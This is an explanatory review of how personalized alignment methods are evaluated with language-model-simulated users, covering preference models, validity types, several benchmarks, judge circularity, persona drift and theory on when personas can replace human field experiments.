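# Testing Personalized Alignment Methods with Language-Model-Simulated Users

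## Personalized alignment, simulated users, and what a valid test requires

Personalized alignment means adapting a language model's behavior to the preferences of an individual user. Developers usually align a model (train it to behave as people want) by collecting judgments from many people and fitting one model to all of them. This works where people agree, but people who disagree all get the same compromise. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people who ask a chatbot for its view on gene editing. One wants clinical figures and the remaining uncertainties, and the other wants an everyday comparison and a plain description of the risks. A personalized model would answer them differently, within limits of honesty and harmlessness that apply to every user.

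The most direct way to test such a model is to ask the people it adapts to, but recruiting them takes time and money, and each person must first supply some record of preferences for the model to adapt to. Researchers therefore often test on simulated users, which are language models that converse, judge answers or generate preference data while playing a person. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *PRISM-X* that public research on methods that learn from users' preferences typically relies on simulated users rather than the people the methods are for. A persona prompt, which tells the language model whom to play, may contain demographics, stated values or a record of past behavior.

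Whether the results of a test with simulated users hold for people depends on the simulated user's role in the test and on what the researcher wants to conclude.

### Learning one person's preferences

Personalized alignment methods learn from preference data. Each record contains a prompt, two answers and a person's choice between them, and for personalization it must also identify who made the choice. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a user planning a trip to Japan picks a list of practical tips over a cultural history, and later picks concrete speaking techniques over an essay on Greek rhetoric. A system can guess from these choices that the same user, when asking about blockchain, would prefer an explanation that compares it to a shared notebook over one about cryptographic hashing.

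To turn choices into something a model can learn from, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a reward, a number for how much the user likes it, and that the chance of a choice depends on the difference in reward:

P(user i picks y₁ over y₂) = σ(rᵢ(x, y₁) − rᵢ(x, y₂)), where σ(w) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ).

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. Pooled training drops the subscript i and fits a single reward function to many people's preferences. If 60% of people pick answer A and 40% pick B, the pooled reward for A is about 0.4 higher than for B, and a model that seeks the highest reward gives A to everyone. Kang (2026) writes in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that the standard procedure treats disagreement between users as noise when it could be a signal.

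The simplest way to personalize is to put information about the user in the prompt, such as demographics, a summary of earlier conversations, or passages retrieved from the user's history. This needs no training and takes effect immediately. But according to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a prompt has limited room, so long histories have to be condensed into summaries that lose detail. Prompts also change the surface of a reply more easily than the reasoning behind it.

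Another approach is to learn a vector (a list of numbers) for each user, as in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024). Training adjusts the vector to fit the user's past choices, and the system places it in front of the prompt as if it were a few extra words. The vector can capture preferences the user never stated. In one version, it is the sum of a part common to all users and a personal offset. If every offset is zero, all users share one vector and the method reduces to ordinary pooled training.

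One can also learn a reward model for each user. Doing this from scratch would take thousands of comparisons per person. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, get around this by assuming that everyone's preferences are mixtures of the same few ingredients:

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ¹φ¹(x, y) + … + λᵢᴶφᴶ(x, y).

The functions φ are base rewards, which the method learns from all users together, and the coefficients λᵢ measure how much each one matters to user i. A new user only has to answer 10 to 20 questions, which the method selects to reduce uncertainty about the coefficients as much as possible. The resulting reward then steers the language model as it writes, without retraining. Real users preferred the personalized replies to GPT-4o's default replies 67% of the time, but because this comparison was with a generic model, some of the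 gain might have come from pooled training as well as personalization.

This last point matters because the evidence that personalization beats good pooled training is mixed. Kang cites some studies in which personalized methods do better and others in which non-personalized baselines match or beat them. The true difference may be small or absent, so the result depends on the quality of the test.

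### The four jobs of a simulated user

The simplest task for a simulated user is to judge fixed answers. The researcher supplies a persona prompt and two or more finished replies or transcripts, and the simulated user picks one or ranks them. Only the judgment can be wrong, because a person would see the same material.

In other tests, the simulated user holds the conversation and then judges it. If its questions differ from those the real person would have asked, the model under test also responds differently, and even a faithful judge would be judging a conversation the real person would not have had. Kirk and colleagues ran both versions, with some simulated users ranking transcripts of human conversations and others conducting their own.

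A simulated user can also supply the history that the method adapts to. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) describes evaluations in which synthetic personas, simulated conversations and model judges replace the human at every step. The paper divides personalization into extracting facts about the user from past conversations, selecting the ones relevant to a new prompt, and writing a reply that uses them. A simulated history can make extraction artificially easy, because a conversation generated from a persona prompt tends to contain the facts in that prompt. With real people, a method has to work from incomplete hints that depend on context.

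Finally, simulated users can supply training data. *HumanLM* (2026) lists this use alongside evaluation and a related use, in which a simulated user provides the reward signal over several turns while a model learns to collaborate. In training, the simulator's errors affect the model itself as well as its test score.

A theorem by Kang about methods like the one above, with shared base functions and personal coefficients, suggests which errors would do the most damage in training. Kang proves that efficient learning requires a diverse population, meaning that the users' coefficients together cover every direction of preference that could change which answer is best. If nobody in the data cares about technical detail, for example, even a very large number of choices contains no information about that preference. When the population is diverse enough, a simple learner's total loss from giving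 second-best answers stays bounded no matter how long it runs; otherwise, the loss keeps growing, at least logarithmically, for every learner in a broad class. The proof concerns users in general, not simulated ones, and assumes a clear gap between each user's best answer and the next best, which real preferences often lack. Still, it seems to imply that if different persona prompts produce nearly the same answers, a failure called persona collapse, adding personas adds records without the diversity the learner needs.

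### Three kinds of validity

In measurement theory, validity is the extent to which a procedure measures what it is claimed to measure (*Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026). No simulator is therefore valid for every purpose. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) similarly argues that validating an AI benchmark means validating a particular claim based on it, and that stronger claims need more evidence. Papers on personalization make three claims that are easy to confuse.

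The claim that method A beats method B on average requires aggregate validity, meaning that simulated users rank the tested methods as real users do on average. The simulation can be wrong about many individual users if the errors cancel out, but agreement on known winners does not fully establish aggregate validity. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison with 156 published experiments in psychology and management. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A simulator with that tendency would show a difference between two personalization methods that real users could not tell apart.

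The claim that a method fits each user requires individual validity, which means that each simulated user prefers what the person it stands for prefers. The claim that a method serves diverse users requires distributional validity, which means that simulated users differ from one another as much as real people do, and in the same ways. They must differ in the same ways because a realistic total can hide errors within groups. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), a study of simulated shoppers, points out that a simulator can reproduce the overall mix of buying decisions while getting the mix wrong both for people who went on to buy and for people who did not, because the errors offset each other. An agent that has to treat different customers differently would learn the wrong lesson from such a simulator.

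Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, made a similar division for agents that build web apps, games and other artifacts with a user. They scored six simulators against 351 real sessions on the ranking of agents, the behavior of the user population, and faithfulness to the individual user. No simulator led on all three. They also deliberately degraded simulators to test which measures would detect the damage. Cutting conversations off early raised the population scores, because the original simulator talked for longer than real users and truncation happened to bring it closer to the right length. Their tasks differ from personalized chat, but a population score could also rise there without the simulator becoming more realistic.

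### Agreement, and the limit that people set

Two measures of agreement recur in this literature. Kendall's tau compares two rankings. If a person and a simulated user each rank four models, there are six pairs of models, and tau is the number of pairs they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by six. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0. Rankings that differ only by one swap of adjacent models give (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the simulated user's favorite is also the person's favorite. Random guessing averages 25% with four models and 50% with two.

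Tau can test different kinds of validity, depending on what is compared. Zhou and colleagues compute it between one overall ranking of agents from simulated users and one from real users, which bears on aggregate validity. Kirk and colleagues compute it for each trial, between a person and that person's simulated counterpart, and then average the results, which bears on individual validity. A simulator can score close to 1 on the overall calculation and close to 0 on the trial-by-trial one, so a tau of 0.9 means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated.

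Simulators should not be expected to predict individuals' answers with 100% accuracy, because people do not answer with perfect consistency themselves. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate and rank four models in the same sitting, the top-rated model was also the top-ranked one in only 68.8% of trials. Other researchers test consistency by repeating the questions later. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which simulated versions of 1,000 people reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The 85% is the simulators' raw accuracy divided by the people's own, not the share of answers the simulators got right.

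Human self-consistency serves as the ceiling because whatever shifts in a person's judgment between two measurements is not in any profile that a simulator could use. A simulator that agrees with someone as often as she agrees with herself is about as good as asking her again. The ceiling is a sensible benchmark but not a mathematical maximum, since a simulator can approach or exceed it by being more regular than the person it imitates. For example, someone who picks A four times out of five, independently each time, agrees with her own earlier answer in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, while a simulator that always picked A for her would be right 80% of the time.

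### Why accuracy and variance are separate requirements

The same arithmetic, applied to a population, shows how a fairly accurate simulator can be useless for testing personalization. Suppose that, out of 100 users, 60 always prefer answer style A and 40 always prefer style B. A pooled model that gives everyone A satisfies 60 users. A perfect personalized method satisfies all 100, so its true gain is 40 points.

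A simulator that always picks A matches 60% of individuals, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But when it replaces the people, the pooled model satisfies every simulated user, and a personalized method that learns from these users also gives them all A, so the measured gain from personalization is zero. A different simulator that ignores who the user is and picks A at random 60% of the time reproduces the population split but matches fewer individuals, 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

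The test's result then depends on where the method gets its history. The table adds another simulator, which draws a preference at random once for each user and keeps it. Gains are in percentage points over always giving A, and the correct gain is +40.

| Simulator | Individuals matched | Simulated split (A/B) | Measured gain, history from simulated users | Measured gain, history from real people |
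|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 60% | 100/0 | 0 | −40 |
| Picks at random, afresh each time | 52% | 60/40 | 0 | −8 |
| Draws a preference once per user and keeps it | 52% | 60/40 | +40 | −8 |

If a simulator produces the right split of choices but draws each choice independently at random, a user's history gives a method no information about that user's next choice. If each simulated user instead has a stable preference, the test recovers the true average gain, even though it assigns the wrong preference to 48 of the 100 people. This holds only if the simulator supplies both the history and the judgments. A method that has correctly learned real people's preferences scores worse than the pooled model under all three simulators, because the simulated judgments do not match those preferences.

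The average match also doesn't show which users a simulator gets wrong. The always-A simulator is right about every A user and wrong about every B user, while the random ones get 40% of the B users right. Yet the always-A simulator would correctly rank a model that always gives A above one that always gives B. Testing a simulator's aggregate validity on unpersonalized models therefore does not establish that it is valid for comparisons that include a personalized one.

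Real simulators show a milder form of the same separation. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reviews a set of digital twins, which are simulators each built from a specific person's earlier survey answers. The twins reached 87.7% of the human ceiling on individual accuracy, but their answers varied markedly less than those of the people they simulated. On new material, the twins' answers correlated with those people's answers at only about 0.20 and shifted toward the population average.

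Giving a simulator more information about the user does not reliably improve both its accuracy about individuals and its match to the real distribution of answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, gave simulators progressively fuller profiles and measured both. In 26% of the steps to a fuller profile, one improved while the other got worse. On a question about the effects of immigration, for example, doubling the share of the profile that one model received made it more accurate about individuals. But its share of "quite good" answers rose from 35% to 44%, when the true share was 31%, and its share of "very good" answers fell from 7% to 3%, when the true share was 11%. Simulating more people did not help much either. The distance between the simulated and real distributions leveled off above zero at around 50 to 100 simulated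 people, whereas larger samples of real answers kept getting closer to the full population.

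## How personalization benchmarks construct and check their simulated users

Researchers often test personalization methods on a benchmark, a published set of users, prompts and scoring rules for comparing methods. Some benchmarks, such as PersonalRewardBench, score methods against real people's choices. Others invent part or all of the user, so their authors must decide where the preferences come from and what to check with people.

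### Personas from census records

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) sampled attributes such as age, ancestry and income from individual survey records published by the US Census Bureau. They added a personality profile based on published statistics about how common each trait is, and took quirks and mannerisms from a hand-picked list. GPT-4 filled in open-ended fields such as lifestyle and screened out contradictory profiles, about 8.5% of the total, which left 1,586 personas. These include a 73-year-old Filipino American Democrat, a retired manager who gardens and talks with her hands, and a ten-year-old girl who hums while she concentrates.

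The prompts came from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talked with language models and rated the answers. The authors kept the questions most likely to divide people, 3,868 out of 8,011. They then produced each preference pair in three steps:

1. GPT-4 answers the question without seeing a persona. This answer stands for what a model would give everybody.
2. GPT-4 reads the persona, criticizes the answer from that person's point of view, and rewrites it.
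3. The dataset records that the persona prefers the rewritten answer.

There are 200 pairs of answers per persona, or 317,200 in total. The procedure assumes that the persona prefers the rewritten answer in each pair. When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time.

The instructions for step 2 also give every persona a preference for short answers. They tell GPT-4 that the persona will hate a long answer, and they forbid a rewrite longer than the original. If GPT-4 followed these instructions, a pooled model that always picked the shorter answer would predict most of the recorded preferences without any information about the user.

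### Users built from reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) avoided persona prompts in *PersonalLLM* because they found the resulting preferences too uniform. They drew 10,402 open-ended prompts from existing datasets and collected eight answers to each, from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and five other models that were strong at the time. Since all eight answers should be good, a choice among them should depend more on taste than on quality.

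To obtain preferences without asking anyone, the authors took ten publicly available reward models. Developers train such models to predict what people in general like, but the ten often disagree about which of several good answers is best. Each simulated user is a weighted mixture of them:

Rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ¹RM₁(x, y) + … + wᵢ¹⁰RM₁₀(x, y).

Here RM₁ to RM₁₀ are the scores that the reward models give to answer y, and the weights wᵢ, which add up to 1, define user i. Suppose there were only two reward models. The first gives answer A a score of 3 and answer B a score of 1, and the second gives A 0 and B 4. A user with weights 0.8 and 0.2 scores A at 2.4 and B at 1.6, so prefers A. A user with weights 0.3 and 0.7 scores A at 0.9 and B at 3.1, so prefers B.

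Each simulated user's weights on the reward models are drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how varied the population is. A very small α puts nearly all of a user's weight on one reward model, so the population falls into about ten types. A large α gives everyone similar weights and therefore similar tastes.

In a population of 1,000 such users, a majority agreed on the best answer for only about half of the prompts. When Zollo and colleagues instead gave a single reward model 1,000 written personas in turn, a majority agreed for close to 90% of the prompts. This suggests that persona prompts can produce too little variety, although a reward model that reads a persona may respond to it less than a chat model that plays one. It does not show that PersonalLLM has the right amount of variety, because the researcher sets that amount by choosing α. Zollo and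 colleagues do not claim to depict human behavior faithfully. They compare their benchmark to ImageNet, an image-recognition test where progress on artificial tasks carried over to real applications.

Reward factorization also assumes this formula when it models each person's preferences as a mixture of a few shared components. The simulated users therefore fit its assumption exactly, an advantage it might not have with real people.

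One of the authors' experiments shows another way to misread a score. They personalized a small model, Llama 3 8B, by showing it answers from the user's history. The model scored higher than with no history even when they showed it the user's least favorite answers labeled as favorites. The authors attribute this to all the answers coming from stronger models, which made even the wrong ones worth imitating. Some of the apparent gain from personalization therefore had nothing to do with the user.

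### Invented preferences with invented histories

*PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) tests whole conversations, whereas PERSONA and PersonalLLM test single replies. It builds 1,500 user profiles from the demographics of real PRISM participants. A language model invents the rest of each profile, which consists of the user's preferences in areas such as films, flights and restaurants, and a summary of the user's past conversations with an assistant. The profiles leave out the participants' own ratings of model answers, which PRISM also contains. A user agent (Claude 3 Sonnet) reads the profile and asks the assistant under test for help with one of 111 tasks, such as booking a restaurant. A judge agent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) then reads the conversation and the profile and rates personalization from 1 to 4.

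Most assistants scored around 2. Giving one of them the summary of past conversations raised its score on single-topic tasks from 2.13 to 2.59, and the paper concludes that interaction history is the most valuable information for personalization. But a language model wrote that summary from the same preferences that the judge used for scoring. In the published example, the profile lists Tom Hanks, Christopher Nolan, Margot Robbie and Quentin Tarantino as favorites, and the summary names all four. The gain therefore shows only that an assistant can use a written list of preferences.

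In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced RealPref, a benchmark that makes the preferences harder to find. They generated its 100 profiles and 1,300 preferences with GPT-4.1, then filtered them by hand. Each user has ten preferences that come up in the conversation history and three that don't but can be inferred from those ten. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics may also want eco-friendly cleaning products.

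In RealPref, a user's conversation history can reveal a preference in four ways, ranging from a plain statement to scattered remarks across several conversations. In one example of scattered remarks, a user asks for tips on sticking to a gym routine and later reports that a flash mob was more fun than any gym session. Models followed preferences less well as the hints became more indirect and the history grew longer. Guo and colleagues call RealPref a "controlled diagnostic benchmark" rather than a complete simulation of real users. Invented users have an advantage for that narrower purpose because the researcher knows exactly which preference the model should have found.

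### Starting from real conversations

*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,500 conversations of 6 to 249 turns from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. The paper rejects synthetic dialogues because conversations written by language models are too similar to one another and the simulated people in them describe themselves too openly, whereas real users often reveal things only by implication. DeepSeek-v3.2 extracted notes about each user, called memories, and human annotators corrected them. GPT-5.2 then wrote test questions based on the memories, and annotators checked the questions too.

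The results support the second reason. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 55% of the memories users stated directly and 0.3% of those they only implied. DeepSeek-v3.2 recovered 54% and 47%, respectively. The two models would have scored about the same on a benchmark whose users state everything directly.

AlpsBench is not a sample of ordinary use, because its authors chose longer conversations and kept only users with at least one implied memory. The conversation histories come from real people, but a model wrote the new questions, and another model judges whether each reply suits the person.

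### What the human checks asked

All five benchmarks compare something with human judgments, but the judgments answer different questions.

| Benchmark | Source of the human judgments | What they were about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSONA, by Castricato and colleagues | 80 crowd workers, each playing one persona | Which answer the persona would prefer | Kappa with GPT-4 mostly 0.6 to 0.8 |
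| PersonalLLM, by Zollo and colleagues | Existing US opinion surveys | How the population divides on survey questions | Similarity of 0.839 out of 1 |
| PersonaLens, by Zhao and colleagues | Three researchers | How personalized each of 100 conversations was | Kappa with the judge 0.52 |
| RealPref, by Guo and colleagues | Graduate students on the project | Which preference the hints imply; how good a reply is | 96% to 98% correct; correlation with the judge 0.85 to 0.89 |
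| AlpsBench, by Xiao and colleagues | Two annotators | Whether memories, test questions and the judge's decisions were right | 73% to 96% agreement with the judge, depending on the task |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each choose between two options equally often, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.6 to 0.8 means they agree in 80% to 90% of cases.

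In PERSONA, the crowd workers played the personas themselves instead of rating GPT-4's role-play. Their instructions said that the person described might not exist, and that they should set aside their own preferences and choose the answer that person would prefer. The high kappa shows that people and GPT-4 form similar impressions from the same description, but both could be wrong about what a real 73-year-old with that background would choose. Castricato and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such role-play can test alignment methods "without the need for human participants."

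For PersonaLens, RealPref and AlpsBench, raters also checked the automated judge. PersonaLens's judge did worst on personalization, the quality the benchmark is meant to measure. Its kappa with the researchers was 0.78 for task completion but only 0.52 for personalization, even though the researchers agreed well among themselves on personalization (0.75 on a related measure). RealPref's judge did better, but that benchmark's raters had the preference in writing and only had to decide whether a reply fitted it.

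Guo and colleagues also ran a check that didn't involve people. They gave a model the multiple-choice questions without the conversation history, and it got 56% right, when guessing would give 25%. The correct option can stand out even without the history. If a user dislikes gym workouts, for instance, the other three options all describe structured workouts. Guo and colleagues recommend open-ended questions instead.

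Testing individual validity requires asking the person a simulated user represents whether it chose correctly, and none of the five benchmarks included this check. It was impossible for PERSONA, PersonalLLM and RealPref because no real person matches a whole profile. PersonaLens combines real people's demographics with invented preferences. AlpsBench has real users, but annotators inferred the users' preferences from the logs.

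A judge can agree well with raters who read the same written preference and still fail to predict what satisfies the user. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), real users judged research reports that a system had personalized for them. Four language models were given the same context as the users, plus examples of earlier judgments, and tried to predict which outputs each user would like. None did better than always guessing the more common verdict.

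PersonalLLM's comparison with opinion surveys comes closest to a test of distributional validity. The similarity score is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one answer distribution would have to shift, and how far, to match the other. The simulated population scored higher than any language model in the original survey study. But the survey questions covered topics such as politics and science, so the comparison does not show that people would divide over PersonalLLM's eight chatbot answers in the same way as the simulated users.

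### When a model agrees with itself

A benchmark is circular when one model, or one family of models, writes the persona, the history, the answers and the verdict. Suppose a model associates old age with wanting short answers and gives that preference to every older persona, although only 55% of older people have it. An assistant from the same family learns the user's age and shortens its replies, and a judge from the same family approves. The assistant scores 100% on these personas but would satisfy only 55% of real older users.

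In PERSONA, GPT-4 completes the personas, writes both answers and chooses between them, so the 96% agreement mainly shows that GPT-4 is consistent with itself. Other benchmarks combine fewer roles. In *LikeBench* (2025), the simulated user both holds the conversation and scores the replies. In *CUPID* (2025), the simulated user that generates the conversation history has a checklist of its own preference, scores each reply against it from 1 to 10, and ends the conversation when a reply earns a 10. This design is meant to bring up every part of the preference at least once, which may not happen with real users.

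Benchmarks do not always show obvious favoritism toward models that helped to build or judge them. In PersonaLens, Claude models simulated the users and judged the results. A Claude model had the best personalization score on single-topic tasks, but Llama 3.1 70B had the best score on tasks that combined several topics. In AlpsBench, DeepSeek-v3.2 extracted the candidate memories and judged the results. It also came first at extracting memories, but led GPT-5.2 by only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.2, which wrote the test questions, led by 0.011 at updating memories. The annotators' corrections should have reduced any advantage, but leads this small are weak evidence that a model is better when it helped to make the test.

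One common precaution is to add a second judge from another model family. *PREFINE* (2025), which presents a method for writing personalized stories, used a judge from the same family as the model that wrote the stories. It cites Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who found that language models recognize and favor their own writing. When a second judge was added, the method's win rate against a strong baseline differed by 5.6 percentage points between the two judges (90% confidence interval 2.3 to 8.9). The paper calls the influence of shared style limited, but a difference of that size could reverse a close comparison.

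Human ratings are a stronger precaution if the raters can judge the quality being tested. *PERSONA* (2026), an unrelated paper of the same name about controlling a model's personality, checked its judge against three human experts and found an average correlation of 0.91. But experts can't judge whether a reply suits a particular stranger as directly as they can judge whether a text sounds extraverted.

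Checking with a second model also misses any mistake that both models make. Castricato and colleagues found that GPT-4, Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Mistral Large largely agreed when they played the same personas, and took this as evidence for the role-play. But models that had learned the same stereotype from similar training text would agree just as much. Distinguishing between these explanations requires preferences from real people.

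### What persona studies report about their users

Many studies do not report enough about their personas for a reader to judge whom they represent. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2023 and April 2025, that ran experiments with synthetic personas. Of these studies, 43% targeted the general population rather than a specific group, and only 35% discussed how representative their personas were. In 60%, the interactions were entirely artificial and unlike the way people normally use a language model. A third reused an existing dataset unchanged, so any flaw in a popular dataset affects several studies.

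The studies came from a search for the word "persona" and include work on bias and robustness, so the percentages describe persona research in general and may differ for personalization benchmarks.

From the review they developed a checklist with six parts:

- **Application:** the task, the capability under test, and the intended use.
- **Population:** the target group, the attributes that describe it, and the format of the personas.
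- **Data source:** whether the personas are new or reused, and how the researchers made them.
- **Ecological validity:** whether the personas reflect the target users and rest on empirical data, and whether the interactions resemble real ones.
- **Reproducibility:** the code, the complete set of personas, and the documentation.
- **Generalizability:** comparisons with other datasets, baselines and social groups, along with funding, ethics, limitations and the authors' own backgrounds.

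PERSONA, one of the 63 studies, would do well on several of these points. Its demographics closely match the US census, its data are public, and the paper discusses its limitations at length. But the checklist has no item on whether simulated users choose what the people they represent would choose, so a benchmark could satisfy every item and still provide no evidence of individual validity. The checklist also has no item on whether one model fills several roles in the test.

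## What theory says about replacing people with personas

Benchmarks would have less need to check simulated users against real people if theory could show that personas are an acceptable substitute. Kang (2026), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, proves a theorem that seems to show this. (The ICML conference lists the paper under a new title, *Simulating Field Experiments for Method Testing*. The theorem is separate from the one about diverse populations in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*.) A field experiment tests a product on real users. In an A/B test, for example, a company shows two versions to randomly chosen users and compares the results. Such experiments can take months to arrange, and Kang asks when a panel of personas can replace them.

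### The theorem

Kang breaks an evaluation into four parts. The panel is the population of people or personas that the evaluators come from. The instrument is the procedure that gets a response from each evaluator, such as a questionnaire for people or a language model with a persona prompt. The aggregation rule turns the responses into one result, for instance by averaging them. The panel size is the number of evaluators who judge each submission.

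The method under test submits either a single reply or a whole system that produces replies, receives a result, and may revise its submission and try again. Together, the four parts determine Q(o | w), the probability that submission w receives result o. If 200 people rate a reply and the benchmark reports their average, Q describes how that average would vary from one group of 200 to the next.

The theorem has two conditions. Under aggregate-only observation, the method receives only the final score, not the individual responses or who gave them. Under method-blind evaluation, the score depends only on what was submitted, not on which method produced it. Human raters easily break this second condition if they know where a text came from. Kang cites studies in which people rated the same advice differently when it was labeled as coming from an AI.

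Kang proves that replacing people with personas is equivalent for the method to a change of population, such as moving the test from New York to Jakarta, if and only if both conditions hold. Under these conditions, the probability of any sequence of submissions and scores is a product of two kinds of factors: the chance that the method submits w given the scores so far, and the chance Q(o | w) that w gets score o. Replacing people with personas and moving to another city both change only Q.

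The persona population in the theorem need not resemble the people a researcher cares about, because any source of scores can count as a population. To show that every such swap can count as a change of population, Kang imagines a panel with a single evaluator who scores exactly as the human panel did, then replaces that evaluator with one who scores as the persona panel did. A simulator that always scored longer replies higher would satisfy both conditions, and so would one that scored at random. Kang acknowledges this, writing that matching outcomes between people and personas is "neither necessary nor expected."

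Kang also concedes that the result can look "almost tautological," because the conditions come close to restating the conclusion. The defense is that developers can check the conditions by inspecting the benchmark, without first settling how well personas imitate people. The conditions are therefore useful as rules for running a benchmark, but meeting them is not evidence of aggregate, individual or distributional validity. A benchmark could meet them even if personas and people would rank the same two chatbots differently.

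The conditions do not rule out circular benchmarks either. Kang notes that an evaluation is still method-blind if evaluators mark a text down for containing the words "as an AI language model", because those words are part of the submission. By the same reasoning, a judge that gives higher scores to the writing style of its own model family is method-blind as long as its scores depend only on the text.

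### Whether personalized methods meet the conditions

Kang does not discuss personalized methods, so what follows is an inference from the theorem and not part of it.

A method that learns from a user's choices has to see those choices and know that they came from the same user. Aggregate-only observation rules out both. Kang illustrates the problem with two benchmarks that report only whether two raters disagreed in their yes-or-no votes on a submission. In the first, each rater votes yes 10% of the time on submission A and 40% on submission B. In the second, the figures are 90% and 60%. The raters disagree equally often in both, 18% of the time on A and 48% on B, so a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell the benchmarks apart.

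Suppose the method can also see the votes. It submits A first, then submits B if the first rater voted yes and A again if not. In one benchmark, it will switch to B 10% of the time, and the raters will disagree about its second submission 21% of the time. In the other, these figures are 90% and 45%. The swap no longer looks like a change of population, even though the scoring of each submission has not changed. Kang adds that revealing stable rater identities would have the same effect. Personalized methods normally take as input the information that counts as a leak in this example.

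Personalized tests also depart from Kang's model in how they assign judges. The model draws a new panel at random for every submission, whereas a reply tailored to one user has to be judged by that user. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, for example, each simulated user represented one participant and received that participant's demographics, self-described values, and written instructions for the language model.

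The theorem can still cover personalization if a developer submits the entire personalization procedure, including the part that learns from users. This is allowed because a submission can be a whole system. The benchmark would run the procedure on many users, let it collect their choices, have each user judge the replies, and report only the average score. The developer would then satisfy the aggregate-only observation condition by comparing finished procedures only by their averages, even though the procedure itself sees individual choices inside the benchmark. A developer who reads individual conversations to decide what to fix no longer satisfies the condition.

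But this only moves the users inside Q, which the theorem doesn't address. All three simulators in the first section's table could meet both conditions in such a benchmark, yet five of the six gains measured with them were wrong.

### When the simulated population changes with the reply

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that simulated users may change from one method to the next, whereas the comparison with Jakarta suggests that one population judges every method. A persona prompt leaves most of a person unspecified, and the language model fills in the rest from context, which includes what the assistant says. In their example, two copies of a 30-year-old man talk to different health coaches. The copy whose coach uses technical language may start to play a serious athlete, while the other plays someone less active. If the second coach gets a higher rating,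 it could be the better coach or could have had a user who was easier to please.

To test for this, Lin and colleagues gave simulated users an age and a sex and had them discuss a book or movie with an assistant. They instructed the assistant to be positive about it in one condition and negative in the other. They then asked the simulated users about traits that the conversation should not change, including race, citizenship and political party. The answers often differed between the two conditions, although two of the smaller models showed very little difference for movies. Adding general demographics to the persona prompt sometimes increased the drift, while adding details relevant to the task usually reduced it. Two personalization methods will rarely differ as sharply as praise and criticism, so drift might be smaller in a typical benchmark.

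Drift does not violate Kang's conditions, because Q can depend on the submission in any way. But drift could inflate the scores of personalized methods in particular. If an assistant wrongly guesses that the user is a serious runner, and the simulated user then starts acting like one, the guess will appear correct.

### What it would take to recover the human result

In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) study when a simulated test reveals how a change affects people, a question Kang's theorem leaves open. Identical distributions of simulated and human responses would be sufficient, but they consider this unrealistic. They prove that two weaker conditions are enough if the researcher also has some human data for converting simulated scores into human ones.

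One of these conditions is surrogacy. If a researcher already knows the simulated response and the user's characteristics, also knowing which version the user saw must not improve the prediction of the real response. The other is comparability, which requires simulated responses to correspond to human responses in the same way in the new test as in the data used for the conversion.

Surrogacy is a demanding requirement for a test of personalization. Suppose a simulated user rates both a generic reply and a personalized one 4 out of 5, while the real person gives the generic reply 3 and the personalized one 5. Because the simulated scores are identical, no conversion of them can recover the difference. This will happen whenever the simulated user misses what makes the personalized reply suit that person.

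Persson and colleagues tried their approach on an archive of A/B tests of news headlines. GPT-4o mini's raw predictions of how often readers would click recovered only 39% of the real effect of changing a headline. The team's plain-language Spotify article, *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, calls headlines a near-ideal case because the outcome is a simple click and language models have learned from a lot of text about what makes headlines engaging. Converting the predictions with human data could close the gap, but researchers can check the two conditions only on changes that people have already tested. The paper concludes that for a new kind of change, a simulated test is correct "only by assumption." A new personalization method is often such a change.

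### How many personas a comparison needs

Kang calls the usefulness of a persona benchmark "fundamentally a sample-size question." The number of personas needed to compare two submissions depends on how far apart their average scores are and how much individual scores vary:

L ≥ (2/κ) · ln(1/δ).

Here L is the number of personas that judge each submission, and δ is the acceptable chance of ranking the two wrongly. The signal strength κ is the squared difference between the two average scores, divided by twice the variance of individual scores. If the averages differ by 0.2 points and individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, κ is 0.02, and keeping the chance of error to 5% takes about 300 personas. Halving the difference quadruples the number of personas needed. The formula assumes that personas respond independently and that average scores follow a normal distribution with the same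 variance for every submission. Kang's full version lets the developer set aside a small share of pairs that are too close to tell apart.

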